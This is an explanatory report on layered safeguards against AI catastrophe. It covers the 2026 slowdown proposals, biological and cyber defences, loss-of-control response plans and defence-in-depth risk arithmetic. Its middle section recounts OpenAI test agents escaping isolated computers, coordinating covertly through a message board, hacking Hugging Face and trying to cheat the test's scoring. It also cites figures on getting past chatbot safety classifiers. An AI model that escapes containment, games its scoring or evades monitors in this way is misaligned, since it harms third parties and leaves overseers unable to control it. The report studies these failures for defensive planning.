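In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which proposes something between a halt and carrying on as before. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but they don't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They say that society "may need the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

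The tools matter because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how any company that did could lose ground to rivals that carried on. IFP, an American policy institute, has since recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research.

In September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's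 computers.

Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would spend the time on better monitoring and operations, alignment, testing, and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model.

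This makes delay a way to build other layers, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. Delay answers the objection about finality only if the extra time produces safeguards that work on systems stronger than the ones researchers can study.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of a year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. NDTV Profit notes that Amodei recognises the risk of secret violations of a global agreement.

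#### What companies did next, and who objected

Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of some of the largest AI companies backed the September essay's call within two days. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and may extend the delay.

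Amodei now wants much of this in law, because one company that refuses to cooperate could endanger everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his proposals. Regulators could block the training or release of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards, although he doesn't suggest specific thresholds. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

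In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little doesn't help and the driver has to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that the most dangerous level of AI is six model generations away. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Under the legal minimum Amodei proposes, they would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

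Other critics think Amodei goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator would become a single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker. He also expects rules for frontier companies to favour those that can afford the most lawyers. Both concerns are fair. Having several agencies with separate powers would reduce the risk of a single point of failure, though the agencies could also come to rely on each other's checks.

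The slowdown has been modest so far. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two new frontier models in November before it paused further general releases. OpenAI's leaders answered Amodei's second essay with their own proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. UA.News notes that Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the essay. The company could lose revenue from a delay but could benefit from rules that bind its competitors.

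### What evidence could settle

Many of these disagreements are about facts, and researchers or governments could test some of them before anyone builds a superintelligence.

| Question | What would support a halt | What would support continuing with layers |
|---|---|---|
| Do lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones? | Safeguards that worked on one generation often fail on the next without warning | Researchers predict in advance which safeguards will fail, and are usually right |
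| Do dangerous abilities arrive gradually? | Large jumps that testers didn't foresee | Steady gains, with early signs in weaker models |
| Will AI systems reliably check each other? | Monitors miss the same staged attacks, or help to hide them | Monitors built on different models catch what the others miss |
| Does AI help attackers more than defenders? | Damage grows even where defenders have the best models | Defenders fix weaknesses before attackers use them |
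| Do safeguards only postpone failure? | Incidents become rarer but much more serious | Small incidents come to light early, and serious ones don't follow |

Countries could also test whether a halt can be verified by agreeing to hide a few test sites and counting how many the other side's inspectors find. If inspectors kept missing large data centres, a halt would be much less attractive, even to someone who accepted everything MIRI says about the danger.

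The tests in the table are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If monitors don't help a model cheat in a staged attack, they may be trustworthy or they may have recognised the test. Interpretability could eventually help researchers tell which, but Amodei, who is keen on it, accepts that current methods are limited.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Amodei points to diseases that AI might cure, and some people who could have benefited would die during a long halt. Somebody who puts great weight on future generations may accept those deaths to avoid a 1% chance of extinction, while somebody with a sick child may not. People also disagree about how much surveillance they would tolerate to prevent a catastrophe, and whether a few companies should be allowed to take such a risk on everyone else's behalf.

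## Which layers protect against AI catastrophe today, and how have they held?

Safeguards against biological attack, cyberattack and loss of human control already exist, but few have faced anything close to a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues judge that efforts to make society more resilient are uneven and largely untested. Most of the evidence comes from smaller events, such as computer worms, epidemics and an intrusion by AI agents in July 2026 that tested several layers at once.

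| Risk | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | AI companies filter answers, and DNA suppliers screen orders | Doctors and health agencies look for unusual diseases and isolate patients | Governments stockpile drugs and masks, and companies develop vaccines |
| Cyberattack | Software companies fix flaws, and users install the fixes | Security teams find intruders and disconnect machines | Owners keep backups and manual controls |
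| AI outside human control | Developers train, test and isolate their models | Developers and data-centre owners shut down copies | Essential services keep a way to work without the affected systems |

### Biological attack

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous biology questions, and some also run *classifiers*, which are filters that check the questions and answers. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that 4.4% of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get past its safeguards succeeded with its classifiers running, down from 86% without them. Soon afterwards, four people still got past the safeguards in every stage of a public contest.

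A filter that misses 4.4% of attempts stops most casual misuse. But someone who makes sixteen independent attempts has about an even chance of getting one through, so the company also needs staff who notice failed attempts and close the account. Neither measure works on an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

A person who has never worked in a laboratory may not be able to do laboratory work even with good advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into a group with AI models and a group with only the internet, then had them attempt laboratory tasks that resembled parts of the work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

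This is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, although chance could explain each of these differences.

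Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and mostly had ten or fewer participants or were short. Governments therefore have to make decisions about current models using evidence about old ones. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

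The difficulty of laboratory work has probably prevented some attacks, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s apparently hurt nobody. The cult later killed people with sarin, a nerve gas. Practical difficulty does little to stop a trained insider. The FBI concluded that an American army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

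Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to do both, and the group says they have about 80% of the world's capacity. But when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 sent them. The test showed that this layer was weak, but an attack might still have failed because making a virus from the fragments takes considerable skill.

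Screening can improve when people test it like this. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported using AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer. Screening software often missed the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work, but still missed some. The researchers found this weakness before any known attacker did.

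Chatbot filters, DNA screening and the difficulty of laboratory work have different weaknesses when the attacker is a novice. But all three fail against a state weapons programme, which has its own experts and can make its own DNA, so the later layers matter most against such a programme.

Doctors, laboratories and health agencies watch for unusual illness, and some cities also test sewage. Early warning is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found a week earlier will have infected only about a fifth as many people. In Wuhan, doctors recognised a cluster of strange pneumonia cases at the end of December 2019, after the virus had probably been spreading for several weeks. A pathogen released in several cities at once would leave health agencies less time to respond.

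Stockpiles are the easiest layer to neglect. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States handed out about 85 million N95 masks, which filter fine particles, from its national stockpile and never fully replaced them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials thought a year of severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

The same stockpile has enough smallpox vaccine for every American, but that vaccine would be useless against a new disease. The first COVID-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was extraordinarily fast. Masks are less effective than a good vaccine, but they work against almost any airborne germ from the first day, so a country that can't predict the pathogen has good reason to buy them.

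### Cyberattack

Security fixes work well when people install them. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaw that the WannaCry worm used to spread around the world two months later. The worm still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, because many organisations hadn't installed the fix or were using outdated software. A security researcher then stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked, but defenders can't count on future attackers leaving a similar weakness in their software.

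Defenders can now expect less than two months between a fix and an attack, since researchers have used GLM-5.3 to develop attacks from Firefox's fixes before users received them. Giving defenders early access to the strongest models, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, helps them find flaws sooner, but it doesn't help a hospital that has nobody to install the fixes.

Separating networks can keep an intruder in an office computer away from the machinery. In December 2015, attackers got from the office networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies into the systems that controlled their substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Crews restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand. The separation between networks had failed, but manual control still worked because it didn't depend on the same computers. A company that removes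 its manual switches to save money could lose this protection without noticing any difference in normal operation.

In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya destroyed much of the shipping company Maersk's computer network. Maersk had about 150 copies of the servers that controlled who could log in, but they all updated one another, and the attack destroyed nearly all of them. One copy in Ghana survived only because a power cut had happened to disconnect it. With its help, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Keeping many copies protected the company against the failure of a single server, but not against an attack that could reach them all.

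None of these attacks came close to killing thousands of people. They show that manual controls and disconnected backups can limit the damage from an attack on a few companies. But a coordinated attack on electricity, telephones and fuel supplies might leave repair crews unable to travel or talk to each other.

### Plans for an AI system outside human control

Plans for regaining control of an AI system are much less mature. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) first distinguishes incidents where people could regain control at extreme cost from those where they couldn't regain it at all. People need a response plan for the first kind. No response plan would help with the second, so he wants governments and companies to change the conditions beforehand, for instance by giving power stations a physical shutdown that only people can operate.

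The response begins with *containment*, which means taking away what the system needs to run and spread, including data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. People must then remove the threat before they restore any of these, because a copy hidden on a distant machine could restart the incident.

Gruetzemacher recommends different methods for accidents and for a system that deliberately resists control. In one kind of accident, groups of AI agents might interact too fast for people to follow and use up electricity or money, even though none of them opposes human control. He suggests *circuit breakers* for such cases, which are automatic interruptions like those on stock exchanges. A system that resists can adapt to each measure, so he would have people escalate deliberately, perhaps isolating a few machines first and, in the worst case, shutting down power grids despite catastrophic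 side effects.

Experience with stock exchanges suggests that designers could get circuit breakers wrong. American exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020 and reopened each time. China abandoned a new circuit breaker within a week in January 2016, after traders seemed to rush to sell before it could stop them. An AI agent that could predict an automatic shutdown might similarly hurry to finish what it was doing.

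Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have worked on parts of the same problem. Gruetzemacher describes a 2025 framework by Somani and colleagues, focusing on whether organisations are prepared and can coordinate, and an outline by Boudreaux and colleagues of the institutions governments would need. Vermeer, also at RAND, studied more drastic ways of stopping a system worldwide, such as shutting down the internet or setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. He and Heitzenrater proposed using limits of physics and information that even a superintelligence couldn't overcome. These limits would push it towards methods more likely to fail or attract notice, such as persuading people to help.

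Resilience can make leaders more willing to use an emergency shutdown. Suppose a suspected incident would kill a million people if it were real, and shutting down a region's electricity would prevent it but kill 10,000. A leader who wanted to minimise expected deaths should order the shutdown if the chance that the incident is real exceeds 1%. If hospitals had better generators and towns had more food, so that the shutdown killed only 1,000, that threshold would fall to 0.1%. Food stores and generators would also help after a storm, which supports Gruetzemacher's claim that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development.

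He leaves out how people would detect and verify an incident, and argues that the response should work even when detection and verification work poorly. That seems optimistic, because a shutdown does nothing until a person or an automatic system triggers it. Shortly after he wrote, OpenAI had trouble with the decision to trigger one.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. It ran them as *agents*, which can use tools and take many steps on their own, inside isolated computers that were not meant to have internet access. Agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through an improvised message board.

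*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' behaviour during six days at OpenAI. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems. About 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, according to a post by Greenblatt (2026) with the same title. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI found that the program didn't make the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

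The damage was far from catastrophic. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models and data it hosts. But several safeguards that should have prevented a break-in failed or were missing.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training models to behave well | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, although some agents refused to join the attack |
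| Isolated test computers | Agents got past them by using software flaws that OpenAI didn't know about |
| Safeguards in OpenAI's public products | OpenAI hadn't applied them to this test |
| Automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning | OpenAI wasn't running it on this test |
| OpenAI's security alerts | One went off in June, but staff let the test continue |
| Hugging Face's detection | It found the intrusion, and staff stopped it |

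OpenAI had deliberately left out some safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. This was reasonable, since a test with every safeguard on could make a model look less dangerous than it is. But it doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, because OpenAI could have monitored the agents without making them less capable. OpenAI had treated the test as a safe place, so it went without both layers and relied on isolation alone.

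#### The warnings before the attack

In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI says responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

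The agents' heavy activity crashed that service on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it, erasing the messages in the process, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the incident hadn't understood that agents were communicating with one another, although colleagues had already seen them do it. Similarly, at Wang Fuk Court, a contractor found that the fire alarms didn't work, but the information didn't reach anyone who acted on it.

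OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI investigated further only after another internal alert on 19 July, and connected its agents with the attack on 20 July. The agents had spent much of the intervening week breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

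Containment at OpenAI then took about nine days. Staff began stopping the tests soon after the alert and disabled the agents' message boards on 20 July. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything that used the main model and closely related models. They stopped all remaining training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI needed this long even though it owned the model, controlled the computers and had never released it publicly.

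#### When safeguards blocked the defenders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system helped sort security alerts and flagged the attack. The company then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, first with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender studying an attack from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's.

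Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and took hours to finish an analysis that would usually take days. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said defenders in this position need nearly the best models within hours or minutes and can't wait for a company to vet them, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

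A safeguard against misuse had therefore obstructed the response to an attack. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but doesn't conclude that companies should remove such safeguards. AI companies could also approve hospitals, electricity companies and other likely targets in advance.

Forlini reports that most of the agents' actions failed. Each failure gave a defender another chance to notice the attack, but the failures didn't stop the agents because they could try so many routes so quickly. Thousands of warnings would have been little help to an organisation that kept good records but had nobody to read them over the weekend.

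#### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI isolated its test computers more strictly, with separate barriers around each test and around the wider network. It also began to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever it gives a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol access to tools during training or testing.

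OpenAI's simplest new rule may be its most useful. When monitoring raises one of its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. The rule will still fail if alarms are so frequent that staff get used to dismissing them.

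OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test of how the monitoring will handle the next incident, because OpenAI had used this one to improve its monitors. Monitoring written reasoning also works best when a model writes down what it is doing. These agents often wrote openly about breaking the rules, but a more capable system might not.

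OpenAI also wants to train agents to stop when a task is impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that could stop without losing credit would have had less reason to look for a way out. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, so this layer may be needed in addition to stronger barriers.

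Some of the new measures could share weaknesses. OpenAI plans to use its own models to search continually for flaws in its defences. These models will work much faster than people, but they might miss the same flaws as the models that monitor the agents. People and other developers' models should therefore also do some of the testing.

TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face* reports that members of Congress responded with a "kill-switch" bill, which would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down autonomous systems. Such a law could make a shutdown faster and more complete. But OpenAI was already able to stop the test in June, and nobody gave the order. A law that also specified who must decide, and how quickly, would address more of what went wrong.

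Outside investigators saw only part of the incident. Their figures cover 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, but the first warnings came in May. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without this access, the public must rely heavily on the company's own account of why its safeguards failed.

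### How competition can weaken several layers

Seemingly separate decisions that weaken safeguards can have the same cause. A company that is afraid of falling behind may shorten its tests, use less computing power for monitoring and hesitate to stop a suspicious training run. It may also release its model before defenders have had time to prepare.

If four independent layers each failed 10% of the time, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. If competition raised each layer's failure rate to 20%, all four would fail together 16 times in 10,000. Someone who inspected only one layer would see its failure rate double but miss the sixteenfold rise in the chance of complete failure.

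In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate. It dropped this promise in a new version in February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. It also committed to publishing risk reports and a plan for improving safety.

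Anthropic's argument may be correct about any single company, particularly one that is more careful than its rivals. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none pauses. The promise would also have been hardest to keep when it was most valuable, with safeguards falling behind and competitors close.

OpenAI hasn't blamed competition for its decision to let the test continue in June, and that decision may have been an ordinary misjudgement. After the intrusion, it paused some training of models it intended to release and held its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It says the work caused significant cost and delay. In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Both companies were willing to lose time after a frightening incident, but each decided how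 long to delay. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few governments had begun to make some of them law.

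## How should a layered plan be drawn up?

An AI developer, an electricity company and a government can each install sensible safeguards and still leave a route to disaster unguarded. A plan has to cover the whole route and set out where to block it, how much to spend at each point and who is responsible.

### Three chances multiplied together

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a simple model for events that could kill everyone. Such an event has to get past prevention and start a catastrophe, then get past response and grow to a global scale. Finally it has to get past resilience, so that nobody survives or the survivors never recover. Each stage has a probability:

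- *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts within some period, such as this century.
- *g* is the chance that it becomes global, if it has started.
- *e* is the chance that it ends in extinction, if it has become global.

The chance of extinction is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Because *g* and *e* already allow for the earlier failures, this calculation doesn't assume that the three defences fail independently. If the event that starts a catastrophe also disables hospitals, *g* has to be high enough to reflect that. A planner who uses the hospitals' failure rate on an ordinary day will get an answer that is too low.

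Because *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, halving any one of the three factors halves *p*. Equal cuts in percentage points, however, can have different effects. Suppose *c* is 20%, *g* is 10% and *e* is 1%, which makes the chance of extinction one in 5,000. Cutting *c* by half a percentage point lowers that chance by only a fortieth, while cutting *e* by the same amount halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to look for the factor they can halve the most times with the money they have.

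They usually recommend substantial spending on all three defences, because each one gets harder to improve. Suppose, with invented prices, that the first halving of any factor costs $10 million, the second $20 million and the third $40 million. Spending $70 million on one defence buys three halvings and cuts the risk to an eighth, while spreading it over all three buys five and cuts the risk to one thirty-second. Someone with only $10 million can afford a single halving, so the advice to strengthen everything applies mainly to large budgets.

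There are exceptions even with a large budget. If a big enough asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so *g* is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. For this risk, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would skip response and spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

One of their examples is an AI system that improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Prevention is difficult because developers don't see the danger coming. The system could grow powerful in one or two large steps, leaving few chances to respond. It could then search for survivors and find them even in remote shelters that might have protected them from a virus. Under the model, this risk seems particularly serious because all three factors could be high, but the model doesn't show which of them anyone could halve.

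Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out how defences affect one another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow both the disease and the scientists working on a treatment. The planner would then have lowered *g* but raised *e*, and would need to estimate both changes.

### Should prevention get more of the money?

If halving the failure rate costs the same for each of the three defences, they are equally useful against extinction, but they differ in how much they help against smaller disasters. A shelter with years of food helps only after prevention and response have failed, while prevention also stops catastrophes that would never have become global.

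Suppose a catastrophe in the example above kills a million people if it stays contained, a billion if it becomes global, and all eight billion if it ends in extinction.

| Improvement | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 21.6 million |
| Catastrophe half as likely to start | 1 in 10,000 | 10.8 million |
| Half as likely to become global | 1 in 10,000 | 10.9 million |
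| Half as likely to end in extinction | 1 in 10,000 | 20.9 million |

Better resilience halves the chance of extinction but barely changes the expected number of deaths, because most of those deaths come from global catastrophes that leave survivors. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a society with aims besides avoiding extinction should lean towards response and especially prevention.

Resilience looks better to someone who gives great weight to future generations, since they would count extinction as a loss of far more than eight billion lives. *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* challenges this too, arguing that saving lives outside catastrophes has indirect effects on the distant future that planners can't neglect. That may be true, but it is very hard to estimate how much a life saved this year changes the world in a thousand years, so the result will depend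 heavily on what the planner assumes.

A plan for cyberattacks can mostly avoid this dispute, because nearly all the disasters it covers fall well short of extinction. It should still replace the final factor with a relevant one, such as the chance that engineers fail to restore power in time.

### What other frameworks add

An electricity company needs a more specific instruction than "strengthen prevention". Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of measures that society can take once a dangerous capability has spread. *Avoidance* makes harmful use less likely, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* reduces the damage if it succeeds.

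Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company could make it harder to find out who works there, which is avoidance, and train staff to recognise such emails, which is defence. As a remedy, it could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in can't be sure which designs are real. Punishment comes after a crime but counts as avoidance, because its main benefit is to discourage future criminals.

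Bernardi and colleagues also treat planning as a three-step cycle. People identify and assess the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure how well they work. The results feed into the next assessment. Knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will complete the cycle. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades after the harm was widely understood.

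Bengio and colleagues sort measures by four functions: resist, absorb, recover and adapt. A second login check helps a company *resist* a cyberattack. Separate networks help it *absorb* the attack by keeping essential services running, and offline backups help it *recover*. Incident reports help other companies *adapt* before the next attack. Separating absorption from recovery is useful because a hospital that needs two weeks to restore its computers must still treat patients in the meantime.

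They also warn that a service can recover and still not work if other services it depends on have not recovered. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

Even a good list of measures doesn't show whether a country has the people and equipment to carry them out. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups of indicators to measure this. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions, such as how much a country relies on digital services. *Coping capacity* covers what the country can use straight after an attack, such as security specialists and emergency plans. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term work, such as training and security standards.

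Applying the framework to Australia revealed gaps in its cyber workforce and room to improve its medical stockpiles. But the assessment had no standard for how much resilience is enough, and many of its figures only ranked Australia against other countries. Some of its information was also out of date. It didn't include an overall score. It also left out loss of control, because nobody had yet defined it well enough to measure a society's preparedness. A government could use the framework to identify a shortage of security staff, but not to estimate how much risk hiring another thousand would remove.

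### Seven steps for drawing up a plan

These ideas can be combined into a procedure:

1. Define the loss that the plan is meant to prevent.
2. Trace the routes that lead to it.
3. Assign a layer to each step on a route, and an owner to each layer.
4. Look for causes that could defeat several layers at once.
5. Compare the cost of each layer with the risk it removes.
6. Rehearse.
7. Set dates and triggers for review.

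The rest of a layered plan depends on how it defines the loss to be prevented. Rethink Priorities counts an AI failure as catastrophic if it leads to at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic losses. A plan based on that threshold would cover many industrial accidents that a plan against extinction could ignore. Setting a target for how often the loss may occur also helps, because without one planners can always justify adding or removing a layer. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

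Nobody can trace every route to a catastrophe, so Murray, Barrett and colleagues suggest listing who might attack, what they might attack and how, and then studying the most relevant combinations. Working backwards from the loss is a useful check. For example, a planner who starts from a city-wide blackout may notice that all the spare transformers are in one warehouse, which a planner who starts from AI models may miss by thinking only of software.

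The owner of a layer should be a person who has the authority and budget to maintain it and can be reached at any hour, rather than a group such as "the industry".

The search for shared causes has to extend beyond the safeguards themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of aviation's deadliest accident, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes to this one, where they blocked the separate route that planes normally used to reach the runway. A safety measure therefore failed because of an event somewhere else. A war or an economic crisis unrelated to AI could similarly weaken several AI safeguards.

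Rehearsals can reveal simple mistakes, such as keeping the instructions for a power cut on a computer. They should also cover the harm defenders might do. Gruetzemacher says the public can't tell whether existing emergency plans would survive a nationwide loss of essential infrastructure, which could happen if a government shut it down to stop an AI system.

### A plan for keeping the lights on

Imagine a government that wants to prevent cyberattacks from leaving a million people without electricity for more than three days. Attackers launch 200 serious campaigns a year against the country's electricity companies. To cause the disaster, they have to obtain a capable AI model, get into a company's network, spread to the controls of many substations, and keep the power off that long. All the numbers here are invented.

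| Step | Chance now | Added protection | Owner | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers obtain a capable model | 0.5 | Restricted release and checks on customers | Head of security at each AI developer | 0.25 |
| They get into a network | 0.2 | Faster fixes and a second login check | Head of security at each electricity company | 0.1 |
| The attack spreads | 0.1 | Separate networks that disconnect automatically | Chief engineer of the national grid | 0.03 |
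| Crews don't restore power in time | 0.3 | Offline backups, manual switches and drills | Head of emergency repairs | 0.1 |

Each chance applies only to campaigns that have got through the earlier steps. Without the added protection, the country can expect

200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6 disasters a year,

or about one every 20 months. The next table shows what different plans achieve. The last column assumes that disasters happen independently of each other.

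| Plan | Disasters expected a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 0.6 | 45% |
| Restrict access to models | 0.3 | 26% |
| Strengthen the other three defences | 0.03 | 3% |
| Do all four | 0.015 | 1.5% |

Strengthening the three later defences reduces the risk far more than restricting models does, but only because the example assumes larger improvements in those defences. Together they cut the risk to a twentieth, while the restriction cuts it to a half. The restriction would match them if developers could reduce attackers' chance of access from 0.5 to 0.025. To do that, they would have to deny attackers capable models in 39 of every 40 campaigns, and keep doing so after other developers caught up.

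The layered plan helps more when the restriction fails. Suppose somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model and every attacker downloads it. The expected number of disasters rises from 0.3 to 1.2 a year if the restriction was the only added protection, but from 0.015 to 0.06 if the other three defences are in place. Both are fourfold increases, but the country could probably tolerate the second for long enough to improve its defences.

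#### What one shared fault can do

Now suppose that all the electricity companies use the same supplier's software to manage logins, networks and backups. A fault in it sometimes lets an attacker get in, spread and lock the repair crews out, all at once. The government has strengthened the three later defences but hasn't restricted models, so attackers with a capable model launch 100 campaigns a year. If the fault defeats the three defences in only 0.1% of those campaigns, it adds

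100 × 0.001 = 0.1 disasters a year.

The total rises from 0.03 to about 0.13, and the fault accounts for more than three-quarters of the new total. Better passwords and faster repairs can't bring the total below 0.1, because the fault bypasses them.

Putting the backups and manual switches out of the software's reach would help much more. The fault could still let attackers in and help them spread, but crews would fail to restore power in only one case in ten, so the total would fall to about 0.04. Restricting models would also help more than it seemed to before, because attackers in this example need a capable model to exploit the fault. If the backups remained exposed, halving access would cut the total from 0.13 to 0.065.

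Even this may be too optimistic, because an attacker who learns about the fault will use it deliberately and may tell others. A fault that had defeated one campaign in a thousand could then defeat most of them within days. The plan should therefore also name an owner for the supplier, with the power to disconnect its software from every company quickly.

### How far to trust the numbers

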